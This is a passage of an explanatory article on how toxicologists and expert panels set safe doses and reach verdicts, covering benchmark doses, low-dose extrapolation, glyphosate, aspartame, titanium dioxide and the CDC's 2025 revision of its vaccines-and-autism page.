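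|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 300 | 20% | 12% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

The small study will usually give a NOAEL of 300 and the large one a NOAEL of 100. A company that used fewer rats would therefore get a daily limit three times as high. Hothorn notes that guidelines recommend tests that correct for the number of dose groups, which reduces false alarms but lets more real effects go undetected.

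EFSA's scientific committee acknowledges in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) that a NOAEL is not necessarily a dose without an effect. For harms that an animal either has or does not have, the estimated effect at the NOAEL averages close to 10%. An earlier version, *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), describes a study of a stomach problem in groups of 10 animals. The NOAEL was 450 milligrams per kilogram, but the data were compatible with harm to as many as 47% of animals at that dose.

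The benchmark dose method corrects this flaw. Toxicologists choose a small effect in advance, usually an extra risk of 10%, where

extra risk = (rate at the dose − rate in controls) ÷ (1 − rate in controls)

If 20% of the control animals have the condition, an extra risk of 10% means a rate of 28%. Toxicologists fit a curve to the results from all the dose groups and find the dose that would cause that rate. They then use the lower confidence limit for that dose in place of the NOAEL. A small or noisy study has a wide confidence interval, which reduces the lower confidence limit and therefore the daily limit.

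In the stomach study, the lower limit was 171 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing by 100 gives a daily limit of 1.7, compared with 4.5 from the NOAEL. The method can also give a less strict answer. In another of Hardy and colleagues' examples, the NOAEL for weight loss was 76 milligrams per kilogram, while the lower limit for the dose that cuts body weight by 5% was 170. The curve was more precise than comparing each group with the controls because it used information from every group.

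A benchmark limit is a dose at which, with 95% confidence, the extra risk to the test animals is below 10%. An effect of that size would be intolerable in people, so toxicologists still divide the limit by the usual uncertainty factors. The limit also depends on which curve is fitted to the data, so More and colleagues recommend averaging the results of several models, 16 of them for measurements such as body weight. The method does not work when no dose has any effect, because there is no curve to fit, so neotame's limit is still based on a NOAEL.

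### What 50 animals cannot show

If none of 50 animals develops a tumour, the earlier formula for studies with no events gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 5.8% for the tumour rate. Among a million people with that risk, 58,000 would develop tumours. Toxicologists try to compensate by giving animals high doses, which should make any effect large enough to see.

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg calculated how many mice it would take to measure a very small effect of radiation directly. A dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. At the time, standard-setting bodies accepted a yearly exposure close to 150 millirems, which would raise the rate by 0.5% if the effect is proportional to the dose. Detecting that increase at 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice.

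The number of mice needed is proportional to the square of the confidence multiplier, which for a one-sided test is 1.645 at 95% confidence and 0.253 at 60%. Dropping to 60% divides the number by about 42, and Weinberg gives it as 195 million. The number is also inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so raising the dose about 30-fold, to 5 rems, would reduce the 8 billion mice to about 10 million. Weinberg called such questions "trans-scientific" because they concern facts but no practical experiment can answer them.

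The Food Standards Agency's *Evaluation of empirical form of dose response* describes a 1970s experiment in which the US National Center for Toxicological Research fed 24,192 female mice various doses of 2-AAF, a chemical that damages DNA and causes cancer. The researchers wanted to find the dose that gives tumours to an extra 1% of mice, a smaller increase than the 4% to 6% that ordinary studies detect.

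Liver tumours increased almost in proportion to the dose. Bladder tumours were rare below 60 parts per million of food and then rose steeply. This was one of the largest animal experiments in toxicology, but the reviewers Purchase and Auton later calculated that the lowest dose group alone would have needed 27,000 mice for its small change in bladder tumours to be statistically significant.

### The "virtually safe" dose

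Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, defined "virtual safety" as a risk of 1 in 100 million and asked for 99% confidence. Nobody could confirm this by experiment, because it would take about 460 million treated mice with no tumours. They proposed calculating the safe dose instead.

Suppose instead that 100 mice receive a dose and none develops a tumour. The highest risk compatible with that result, *P*, satisfies

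(1 − *P*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.01, so *P* = 4.5%

The next step needs an assumption about how risk falls with dose. Mantel and Bryan used the probit model, which treats each animal as having its own tolerance and assumes that the logarithms of these tolerances follow a bell curve. Any risk then corresponds to a position on the curve. A risk of 4.5% lies 1.695 standard deviations below the middle, and a risk of 1 in 100 million lies 5.612 below it. The distance between them is

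5.612 − 1.695 = 3.917

Mantel and Bryan assumed that each tenfold cut in dose lowers the risk by one probit, or one standard deviation. The virtually safe dose is therefore lower than the dose the mice received by a factor of 10^3.917, or about 8,300.

| Mice, none with a tumour | Highest compatible risk, 99% confidence | Virtually safe share of the tested dose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 1/190,000 |
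| 50 | 8.8% | 1/18,000 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 1/8,300 |
| 500 | 0.92% | 1/1,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.46% | 1/1,000 |

Under this system, regulators do not need to set a minimum study size, because the permitted dose rises when a company tests more animals. *Estimating 'safe' levels, a hazardous undertaking* contrasts this with rules that become much stricter once a test clearly shows cancer, which may discourage companies from testing carefully.

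The method also works when some animals develop tumours. Mantel and Bryan applied it to an experiment with 12 doses of methylcholanthrene, a potent carcinogen. The best result came from a dose of about 0.001 milligrams, at which none of 41 mice had tumours. They added 38 tumour-free mice from two higher doses, reasoning that a mouse unharmed by a high dose would have been unharmed by a lower one. With these 79 mice, they calculated a virtually safe dose of 0.00000009 milligrams. *An improved Mantel-Bryan procedure for 'safety' testing of carcinogens* later added a better way to allow for tumours that occur without the chemical.

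Mantel and Bryan acknowledged that the figure of 1 in 100 million was arbitrary. *Proposal for Toxicity-Testing of Drugs*, written soon afterwards, suggests that the acceptable risk should depend on the substance's use, perhaps 1 in 100 for a cancer drug but less than 1 in 100 million for a decorative cosmetic.

The slope of the dose-response curve matters more. Mantel and Bryan considered a slope of one cautious because ordinary poisons have slopes of 10 to 50 and antibiotics about 3. But they could not observe the slope at very low doses. The table compares their assumption with a straight line, where a tenfold cut in dose cuts the risk tenfold. Both calculations start from the 4.5% limit for 100 mice.

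| Share of the tested dose | Risk with Mantel and Bryan's slope | Risk on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 280 | 1 in 220 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 750,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1/8,300 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 180,000 |

The two assumptions nearly agree at a tenth of the tested dose, where an experiment might check them, and differ more than 500-fold at the dose that matters. In *Statistics vs safety factors*, Weil (1972) rejected this kind of extrapolation and recommended dividing the lowest dose that causes cancer by a large fixed factor, such as 5,000. A fixed factor is simpler but also rests on judgement, and it does not reward a company for running a larger study.

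### Thresholds and straight lines

Supporters of the straight line argue that a DNA-damaging chemical might start a cancer by altering a single cell, so no dose is entirely safe. They add that many tumours arise without the chemical, and if it adds to the process causing them, even a small dose should cause a proportionate number of extra tumours. Supporters of a threshold reply that the body breaks down small amounts of many chemicals and repairs much of the damage to DNA, so harm may begin only when the dose overwhelms these defences.

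The straight-line model for chemicals came from radiation research. *Troubled History of Cancer Risk Assessment*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the model, reports that a US scientific panel recommended it for genetic damage in 1956. A later panel based its support on William Russell's experiments with more than 2 million mice, a tiny fraction of Weinberg's 8 billion.

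The experiment with 24,192 mice did not settle whether 2-AAF has a safe dose. Its investigators saw a nearly straight line and dismissed the idea of a threshold. A Society of Toxicology task force reanalysed the data, accounting for when tumours appeared, and concluded that 2-AAF had no effect on bladder tumours below 60 parts per million. Purchase and Auton found that the bladder results seemed to show a threshold when they plotted only the dose on a logarithmic scale, but much less so when they also plotted the tumour rate on one.

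William Waddell also plotted the dose logarithmically and reported thresholds for both liver and bladder tumours. Critics replied that a logarithmic scale cannot show a dose of zero, so the method left out the control animals. They also said that the apparent threshold came from the way the graph compressed the data.

Two other very large experiments gave different results. Richard Peto and colleagues gave 4,080 rats two nitrosamines, chemicals that occur in some foods. Below 1 part per million in drinking water, liver tumours were roughly proportional to the dose. About 25% of rats developed them at 1 part per million, and an estimated 2.5% at 0.1 parts per million. Tumours of the oesophagus, which never occurred in untreated rats, did not follow a straight line at low doses.

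The other experiment used 40,800 rainbow trout, which are cheaper to keep than rodents and rarely develop liver cancer. This allowed George Bailey and colleagues to detect an increase in liver cancer as small as 0.02%. As the dose fell, the cancer rate fell faster. Extrapolating in a straight line from the high doses gave 0.126 parts per billion as the dose with a one-in-a-million risk. Two curves that fitted all the data gave 66 and 186 parts per billion, about 500 and 1,500 times as high. The straight-line estimate was very conservative for this carcinogen in trout, but the curves also extrapolated well below the lowest rate the researchers could measure, and results for one chemical in one species cannot establish a general rule.

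Regulators mostly choose how to set a permitted dose according to how the chemical causes cancer. If it does not damage DNA directly, they usually assume a threshold and divide a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) or benchmark limit by about 100. If it does damage DNA, American agencies generally assume that risk falls in proportion to dose below the benchmark limit. Going from a 10% risk at that limit to one in a million then means dividing the dose by 100,000, so the choice of method can change the permitted dose a thousandfold.

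EFSA avoids naming a safe dose for carcinogens that damage DNA. It divides the benchmark limit by people's exposure and generally treats a result of 10,000 or more as low concern. This ratio shows which chemicals deserve attention first but does not estimate how many people will develop cancer.

Acrylamide forms when people fry or bake starchy food. *Mode of action-based risk assessment of genotoxic carcinogens* reports that rats given acrylamide developed tumours even at the lowest dose tested, so the study could not reveal a threshold. EFSA found the ratio for people low enough to be a concern, although studies of diets and factory workers had not shown that acrylamide causes cancer in humans. Those studies cannot exclude a small increase in risk, for the reasons that apply to all health records.

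### Comparing modified crops with ordinary ones

Toxicologists cannot feed rats 100 times the normal amount of maize, because the animals could not eat that much and any diet close to it would be badly unbalanced. For genetically modified crops, European regulators instead check whether the crop's composition falls within the range found in ordinary varieties that people already eat.

EFSA's 2010 rules require a company to grow the modified crop at eight or more sites, next to its closest conventional relative and several ordinary varieties. Hilko van der Voet and colleagues described the statistics in 2011. Analysts first test whether the modified crop differs from its relative, at the 10% significance level. If they compare 60 nutrients and other substances, about six will appear to differ by chance even if the two crops are identical.

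They therefore also run an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the crop lies outside the natural range. They estimate that range from the variation among the ordinary varieties. Suppose the range for protein is 8 to 12 grams per 100 grams.

| Modified crop's average (90% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 10.8 (10.5 to 11.1) | Equivalent |
| 11.8 (11.4 to 12.2) | More likely equivalent than not |
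| 12.3 (11.8 to 12.8) | More likely not equivalent |
| 12.9 (12.5 to 13.3) | Not equivalent |

If the conventional relative averaged 10.2 grams, the crop in the top row could differ significantly from it and still be equivalent to ordinary varieties.

The range is the weak point because a company can widen it by including unusual varieties, and its limits describe what farmers grow, not what is healthy. A crop outside the range isn't necessarily harmful, and one inside it may still contain a new substance that nobody measured. Regulators therefore assess any new protein separately, and a 2013 EU regulation also required 90-day feeding studies in rats for many modified crops.

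### Leaving out the two-year rat study

In August 2022, ICH gave drug companies a way to avoid the standard two-year rat cancer study, which uses 400 rats when it has three dose groups and a control group. A company can argue that other evidence already shows whether the drug is likely to cause cancer in people, and that the rat study would add nothing useful. It has to consider the biology of the drug's target, effects on other targets, genetic damage, hormonal changes, suppression of the immune system, and any abnormal tissue growth in shorter rat studies. It usually still has to test for cancer in mice.

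Some support for this came from Frank Sistare and colleagues at several drug companies, who in 2011 examined 182 medicines already tested in two-year rat studies. They looked for three warning signs: genetic damage, hormonal changes, and suspicious tissue changes in earlier rat studies. Of the 66 medicines that caused tumours, 52 had at least one sign. Of the 76 medicines with no signs, 62 caused no tumours and 14 did.

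Finding no warning signs therefore lowered the chance of tumours in rats from 36% (66 of 182) to 18% (14 of 76). The remaining probability depends on where one starts. If only 10% of a group of drugs caused tumours and the signs worked equally well, the chance after a clean result would be about 4%:

(0.10 × 14/66) ÷ (0.10 × 14/66 + 0.90 × 62/116) = 0.042

Sistare and colleagues judged that the tumours in the 14 missed cases were of doubtful relevance to people. That is plausible, since some tumours arise through processes that occur only in rodents, but the judgement came from companies that would save money by dropping the study. The ICH approach uses more evidence than these three signs, and regulators have to agree with the company's reasoning. A clean result still supports only a judgement that cancer is unlikely and does not set an upper limit on the risk.

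### Tests without animals

An animal study can mislead if the animals lack the feature through which a drug harms people. In 2006, six volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells, at one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Researchers later found that certain immune cells in the monkeys lacked the molecule that the antibody binds to in people.

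Such failures are one reason regulators are moving to tests on human cells, miniature organs and computer models. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. That December it proposed letting companies skip or shorten long monkey studies for many antibodies. In November 2025 the British government said it would end required animal tests for skin irritation, eye irritation and skin allergy by the end of 2026.

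Skin allergy is easier to assess without dosing people because scientists know the main steps by which a chemical causes it. The chemical binds to proteins in the skin, activates skin cells and then activates immune cells. An international guideline from 2021 uses one laboratory test for each of these three steps and accepts the result on which at least two tests agree. This combination matched human data at least as well as the standard mouse test did, so a negative result can support a fairly direct conclusion about people.

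A cell test can also yield a numerical limit, as it did for neotame. High concentrations of neotame disrupted the distribution of chromosomes in laboratory cells, and no validated animal test could show whether this might happen in the throat or stomach. Castle and colleagues calculated a benchmark limit of 156 milligrams per litre, nearly eight times the maximum of 20 milligrams per litre permitted in drinks. The highest level that companies reported using was 7 milligrams per litre. Castle and colleagues were also reassured by the absence of tumours in long studies of rats and mice, evidence that a regulator relying on cell tests alone would not have had.

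Cancer, infertility and damage to a developing brain are much harder to rule out with cell tests. They can take months or years to develop, involve several organs, and result from a substance the liver makes from the original chemical. A negative cell test means little without a positive control. Even with one, it shows only that the substance did not trigger one process at the concentrations tested. Toxicologists also need a model of how much of the substance reaches the relevant organ before they can convert those concentrations into a daily dose.

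The case for these tests is strongest where regulators have no data. The Council of Canadian Academies' *Integrating Emerging Technologies into Chemical Safety Assessment* (2012) cites an estimate that toxicity data were missing for 87% of chemicals on the market. Animal tests are too slow and expensive to fill that gap. The National Academies' *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023) cites an earlier warning that risk assessments leave such chemicals out and so, in effect, treat them as harmless.

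## How panels turn evidence into a verdict

Studies of people, animals and cells often give conflicting results. Regulators therefore ask panels of experts to weigh all the evidence, and a panel usually must choose its conclusion from a fixed list of phrases. These lists have several phrases for degrees of suspicion but at most one for the absence of harm, and that phrase does not specify a margin below which an increase in risk counts as insubstantial.

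### From studies to a category

In *Adverse Effects of Vaccines* (2012), the Institute of Medicine, then part of the US National Academies, explained unusually clearly how it reached its conclusions. Its committee assessed 158 possible links between a vaccine and a health problem, most of them taken from compensation claims.

A librarian first searched the medical databases in three waves, and the committee posted its reading list online so that the public could point out omissions. The committee used almost no unpublished data. Similarly, IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, considers a company's unpublished study only if enough of it is public for outsiders to check the methods and results (*Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble*, 2019). Pesticide regulators rely heavily on unpublished company studies, so they and IARC may start with different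 evidence.

The vaccine committee then graded the population studies for bias and precision. It gave its top grade, "high", only when at least two studies with negligible flaws agreed. A single study, however large, could not settle a question without good evidence of a mechanism.

The committee also set aside studies in which nobody had the health problem. Such a study puts an upper limit on the risk by the rule of three. The committee knew that others might use the studies to set such a limit, but it did not see that as its job, which was to decide whether a vaccine causes a harm.

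Finally, the committee combined the population studies with mechanistic evidence (case reports, animal experiments and laboratory work). Mechanistic evidence could only count in favour of a link, while population studies could also count against one. One convincing case could outweigh several large studies that found no increase. If doctors isolate the vaccine's strain of virus from a patient with symptoms, the vaccine has probably caused harm at least once, and the large studies show only that this is rare.

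| Verdict on a causal link | Number out of 158 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence convincingly supports it | 14 | MMR vaccine and fever-related seizures |
| Evidence favors acceptance | 4 | HPV vaccine and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) |
| Evidence favors rejection | 5 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Evidence is inadequate to accept or reject it | 135 | Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine (DTaP) and autism |

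Thirteen of the 14 convincing links depended on mechanistic evidence, and the link between meningococcal vaccine and anaphylaxis rested on a single case. Such a verdict doesn't show how common the harm is, because a vaccine can definitely cause a harm and still add very few cases. In 2016, Michael McNeil and colleagues found 33 cases of anaphylaxis after 25 million doses of various vaccines, or 1.3 per million.

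Case reports can also mislead. The committee gave a case more weight if doctors had ruled out other known causes, but the real cause may be one nobody can test for yet. CIDRAP's *A gap is not a finding* describes 14 children who had a severe seizure within 72 hours of a whooping cough vaccination and later developed lasting epilepsy. Doctors diagnosed brain damage from the vaccine. In 2006 researchers found that 11 of the children had mutations in a gene that controls electrical signals in the brain. A later study of 40 children with such mutations suggested that vaccination could bring the first seizure forward by about eight weeks but did not make the disease worse.

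### Categories for a negative result

"Favors rejection" was the strongest negative verdict the vaccine committee could give. It required more than one good population study showing no increase in risk, and no strong or intermediate mechanistic evidence of a link. The committee had four such studies for MMR and autism, and two for flu vaccine and Bell's palsy, a form of facial paralysis. An earlier panel, the Immunization Safety Review Committee, reached the same verdict in 2004 for autism and MMR, and for autism and vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.

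The Institute of Medicine had no category for evidence that convincingly shows no link, because it considered the absence of a link virtually impossible to prove. Even a vaccine that lowers the average risk might harm a few unusually vulnerable people. The committee also warned that a finding of "inadequate" evidence does not mean a vaccine is safe or unsafe. This category covers everything from conflicting studies to no studies, and panels still use it often. In its review of Covid-19 vaccines, the National Academies (2024) had enough evidence for 20 conclusions about specific harms and too little for 65 others.

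The EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines include the phrase "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". The agency can use it, for example, when good studies find no cancer in either sex of two animal species, or when animals develop tumours through a process that does not occur in people. It can also restrict the phrase to certain doses or routes of exposure. Chloroform causes tumours in rodents at doses that kill cells and force the tissue to regrow. The EPA calls it likely to cause cancer in people at doses high enough to have this effect, and not likely to cause cancer at lower doses.

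Until 2019 IARC had a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans", which usually required evidence from both people and animals suggesting that a substance does not cause cancer. The human evidence had to come from several good studies with an upper confidence limit close to a relative risk of 1. The conclusion applied only to the cancers, exposures and length of follow-up in those studies. None of these bodies has come closer than this to requiring a negative result that puts an upper limit on the risk. Only caprolactam, a chemical used to make nylon, ever qualified, out of about 1,000 substances and other agents.

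IARC's advisers recommended merging Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans", into Group 3, "not classifiable". They explained that IARC reviews only agents already under some suspicion, so there is almost always some evidence of a hazard. A definitive negative finding would also require studies covering every vulnerable group, every kind of exposure and every type of cancer. They encouraged panels to state within Group 3 that an agent is probably not carcinogenic when the evidence supports it.

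The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, lists the loss of Group 4 among the main flaws in IARC's new rules. It has a point, because Group 3 now includes both well-studied substances with reassuring results and substances that nobody has tested properly. But Group 4 was of little use to industry, because IARC had placed only one agent in it in decades. IARC's findings on particular cancers can be more informative than its overall classifications. In 2016, IARC placed coffee in Group 3 but also found evidence suggesting that coffee does not cause cancers of the breast, prostate, pancreas, liver or womb lining.

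### Glyphosate

In March 2015 IARC classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a cancer hazard, and the EPA later called it "not likely" to cause cancer.

The panels were partly answering different questions. IARC assesses the evidence for a hazard, not the size of the risk. Its panel also considered farm workers and commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients. The regulators concentrated on glyphosate itself and gave more attention to residues in food. But EFSA also judged whether glyphosate is a hazard, so the difference between hazard and risk cannot explain the whole disagreement.

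The panels also relied on different studies. In 2019 Charles Benbrook, who has testified for people suing over Roundup, compared the tests for genetic damage that IARC and the EPA had used. IARC relied mainly on published studies, 70% of which found damage, while the EPA relied mainly on unpublished company studies, 99% of which found none. Both sets may be biased, since journals prefer positive results and companies prefer negative ones.

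Panels can draw different conclusions even from the same experiment. In a 1983 study for Monsanto of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, kidney tumours occurred in 1 of 49 untreated male mice and in 0 of 49, 1 of 50 and 3 of 50 mice at increasing doses. A test for a trend across all four groups gives a P value of 0.034, and IARC counted the result as evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in animals. Comparing only the top dose with the controls gives a P value of about 0.32. The EPA did not attribute the tumours to glyphosate, partly because this comparison was not statistically significant.

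None of the verdicts includes an upper limit on the risk, although the largest human study provides one. In 2018 Gabriella Andreotti and colleagues reported on 54,251 American pesticide applicators. The rate of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, among the most heavily exposed quarter of glyphosate users was 0.87 times the rate among people who had never used it (95% interval 0.64 to 1.20). The interval excludes an increase above 20%, or about 4 extra cases per 100,000 people a year. However, more than a third of the applicators did not complete the follow-up questionnaire, so the researchers estimated those applicators' later use.

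A 2019 analysis combined this study with five smaller ones and found a 41% higher cancer risk among the most exposed people, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 75%. The smaller studies asked people with and without cancer to remember which pesticides they had used, and people with cancer may try harder to remember. The evidence makes a large increase unlikely but does not settle whether there is a small one.

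In June 2022 a US appeals court overturned the EPA's finding. The EPA had said it could not reach a conclusion about non-Hodgkin lymphoma but had still chosen "not likely" over a less certain category. The agency withdrew its decision that September and later set 2026 as its target for a new one.

In 2023 the European Union renewed its approval of glyphosate until December 2033. New evidence has prolonged the dispute. In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute in Italy reported tumours in rats exposed to glyphosate from before birth, at doses as low as the EU's acceptable daily intake. Late that year, a journal retracted an influential 2000 review that had found glyphosate safe, partly because Monsanto employees may have helped write it without being credited.

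### Aspartame and titanium dioxide

For aspartame, the difference between hazard and risk explains more of the disagreement. IARC's "possibly carcinogenic" category can rest on a single kind of evidence, while "probably" needs at least two, one of them from people or human cells. In 2023 IARC classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic", mainly because a few studies linked artificially sweetened drinks to liver cancer, though it could not rule out chance, bias or confounding in them. The international food additives committee found the human evidence unconvincing and kept its daily limit. Both verdicts can be right, because there can be enough evidence for a weak suspicion but not enough to change how much people may eat. Neither body has since changed its position.

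But the food committee's verdict does not set an upper limit on how much aspartame could raise cancer risk. A French study of 102,865 adults, published in 2022, found 15% more cancers among people who consumed larger amounts of aspartame than among those who consumed none (95% confidence interval 3% to 28%). A confounder could explain this if its associations with aspartame and with cancer each had a risk ratio of about 1.6. Excess weight is one candidate, since people who are already overweight may choose diet drinks. The study is weak evidence that aspartame causes cancer, but it does not rule out a 15% increase.

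The panels disagreed about how to treat missing evidence on titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in sweets and icing. In May 2021 EFSA concluded that it could not rule out that the pigment damages DNA, so it could not set a safe daily amount. Some tests had found broken DNA strands and damaged chromosomes, though not gene mutations. The body absorbs very little of the pigment, but the smallest particles can accumulate. The EU withdrew approval for the pigment as a food additive in 2022.

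The international food additives committee reached the opposite conclusion in 2023. It relied partly on a two-year experiment in which rats and mice ate food containing up to 5% titanium dioxide and did not develop more tumours. EFSA had found no suitable cancer study of the smallest particles, so it did not consider the old experiment sufficient. Britain, Canada and Australia reviewed the pigment and kept it legal. The US FDA began considering a petition to ban it in 2023, and in 2025 listed it among the food chemicals under review.

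### The CDC's sentence about vaccines and autism

On November 19, 2025, the CDC rewrote its web page *Autism and Vaccines*. The agency now states there that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism" and calls the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" not evidence-based. Those words remain as a heading with an asterisk. Kennedy had promised Senator Bill Cassidy not to remove them, according to FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*.

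The CDC's strongest argument concerns vaccines that researchers have rarely studied on their own. The agency correctly quotes the 2012 verdict that the evidence on DTaP and autism was "inadequate", and federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 did not change that verdict. The 2012 committee found only one DTaP study, which reported a link but used voluntary reports of side effects and had no unvaccinated comparison group.

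For hepatitis B vaccine, the 2014 review found one acceptable study, in which parents reported autism three times as often in children vaccinated in their first month as in those vaccinated later or not at all. The reviewers judged this insufficient to show a link. The CDC adds that no study has ruled out autism as an effect of any of the seven vaccines recommended before a child's first birthday.

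Scientists reply that researchers have studied most of these vaccines together, by testing specific theories about how they might cause autism. Researchers first examined MMR, then thimerosal, and later aluminium salts and the number of vaccines children receive. A 2013 study looked at the total number of vaccine proteins and sugars children had received by age two. None of this work found a link to autism. Anders Hviid, who led the Danish studies of MMR and aluminium, called the CDC's argument "a reversal of the burden of proof".

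These studies answer most of the CDC's objection. They would be less likely to detect a harm specific to one vaccine, particularly one without thimerosal or aluminium, such as rotavirus vaccine. This is a gap in the research, but it is not a sign of harm. The 2012 committee judged the evidence "inadequate" for 135 of the 158 links it examined, so that verdict on DTaP and autism does not suggest that autism is a likely effect of the vaccine.

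The CDC concedes that earlier reviews found strong evidence against a link between MMR and autism. It objects that the 2012 committee relied on only four studies, that critics have faulted those too, and that such studies "cannot prove causation". But the committee discarded weak studies for every link it examined, and its top grade required at least two studies. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that a randomised trial would be unethical.

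The CDC also doubts that Danish results apply to American children, who follow a different vaccination schedule. Hviid sees no reason why the results would not apply. Studies in other countries, including the United States, have also found no link. Technology Networks' *No Link Between MMR Vaccine and Autism, Study Finds* describes a national study by University of Washington researchers, who found no association among more than 2.5 million children.

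The agency's case against aluminium is weaker. It cites a 2014 study in which autism diagnoses rose along with the amount of aluminium in the vaccination schedule, but anything else that increased over the same years would show a similar pattern. It also cites a 67% increase in Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born from 2007 to 2018, reported in the supplement to the Danish aluminium study. That study's main analysis found no increase in autism, and the supplement contained more than 540 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and aluminium had no effect, about 13 would show a significant increase by chance.

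The presidents of two of the National Academies also objected to the CDC's use of the Academies' work. In *Statement on CDC's Changes to Guidance on Vaccines and Autism*, McNutt and Dzau (2025) wrote that the CDC had left out essential context, and they endorsed the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, based on the Academies' wider work and the scientific consensus. That statement goes further than the 2012 committee, which had no category for such a conclusion and left DTaP undecided. It is a reasonable short summary for parents, but it does not give the limits that the studies support.

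### Why the size of the increase matters

The CDC says studies have not ruled out an increase in autism, but it does not say how large an increase. Without a size, no amount of research could make that statement false. If a vaccine has no effect and researchers compare equal numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children, the earlier formula gives the number of autistic children the study would need for a 90% chance of ruling out an increase of a given size.

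| Increase to be excluded | Autistic children needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4,627 |
| 2% | About 107,000 |
| 1% | About 424,000 |
| 0.1% | About 42 million |

The world has an estimated 62 million autistic people. A study that included two-thirds of them could exclude an increase of 0.1%, but someone could still say that it had not ruled out an increase of 0.01%. (The Danish MMR study could exclude increases above 2% with only 6,517 cases because its estimated hazard ratio was below 1.) The CDC's sentence would be equally true of bread or shampoo. Mandell gives the example of driving during pregnancy, since nobody has proved that it does not cause autism.

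Adding a number makes the claim meaningful. For MMR, the CDC could have written that the largest Danish study did not rule out an increase in risk of up to 2%, which few parents would find alarming. For DTaP, it could have written that the reviews it cites give no upper limit. That would identify the missing research without suggesting that the vaccine is dangerous.

The same applies to the CDC's point about vulnerable children. If 1% of children were vulnerable and a vaccine doubled their risk of autism, the average risk would rise by 1%, which the Danish limit allows. If the vaccine quadrupled their risk, the average would rise by 3%, which the limit excludes.

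EFSA also said that it could not exclude a harm from titanium dioxide, but it had laboratory evidence of a particular kind of DNA damage, and EU law requires evidence that an additive is safe. Removing a white pigment from sweets does not harm anyone's health, whereas parents who refuse vaccines because of an unspecified possible harm leave their children exposed to measles and whooping cough.

### The promised federal review

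The CDC says on its page that it will add the results of the Department of Health and Human Services' "comprehensive assessment" of the causes of autism. The assessment would include ways vaccines might cause it, such as inflammation of the brain or effects on children with mitochondrial disorders, which impair how cells produce energy. Kennedy had said in April 2025 that the government would know the causes of autism by that September.

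By June 2026 the project was still looking for data. Seitz and Tahir (2026), in *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans' Medical Records*, report that Kennedy wanted to examine millions of people's health records through state organisations that help hospitals and doctors share them. One in Nebraska was cooperating and had received millions of dollars in federal money.

Two months later, Kennedy had still produced no evidence that vaccines cause autism, according to *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026). Helen Tager-Flusberg, who runs the Coalition of Autism Scientists, called it "about the most closed project that I've ever heard of". Outsiders therefore cannot check which studies the project has included or how it grades them, as they could with the 2012 committee.

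In December 2025 a World Health Organization committee reaffirmed that vaccines do not cause autism and found no association between autism and the aluminium in some vaccines, according to Global Issues' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). The review covered 31 studies published since 2010. Jayanta Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, told the Senate, "I have not seen a study that suggests any single vaccine causes autism," according to *Trump NIH Head Admits No Study Backs Autism Vaccine Link* by Protect Our Care, an advocacy group critical of the Trump administration.

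Vaccine policy still changed in January 2026, when the CDC's acting director approved a new childhood schedule that federal officials had written without the usual advisory committee process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*. On August 10 President Trump ordered a further reduction in childhood vaccines. The order did not mention autism, but Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in cases. In November *Whopper of the Week* (2026), an opinion piece from Defend Public Health, a group that opposes Kennedy's policies, still called the autism project secretive and accused Kennedy of moving hundreds of millions of dollars in research money to the study of environmental causes of autism.
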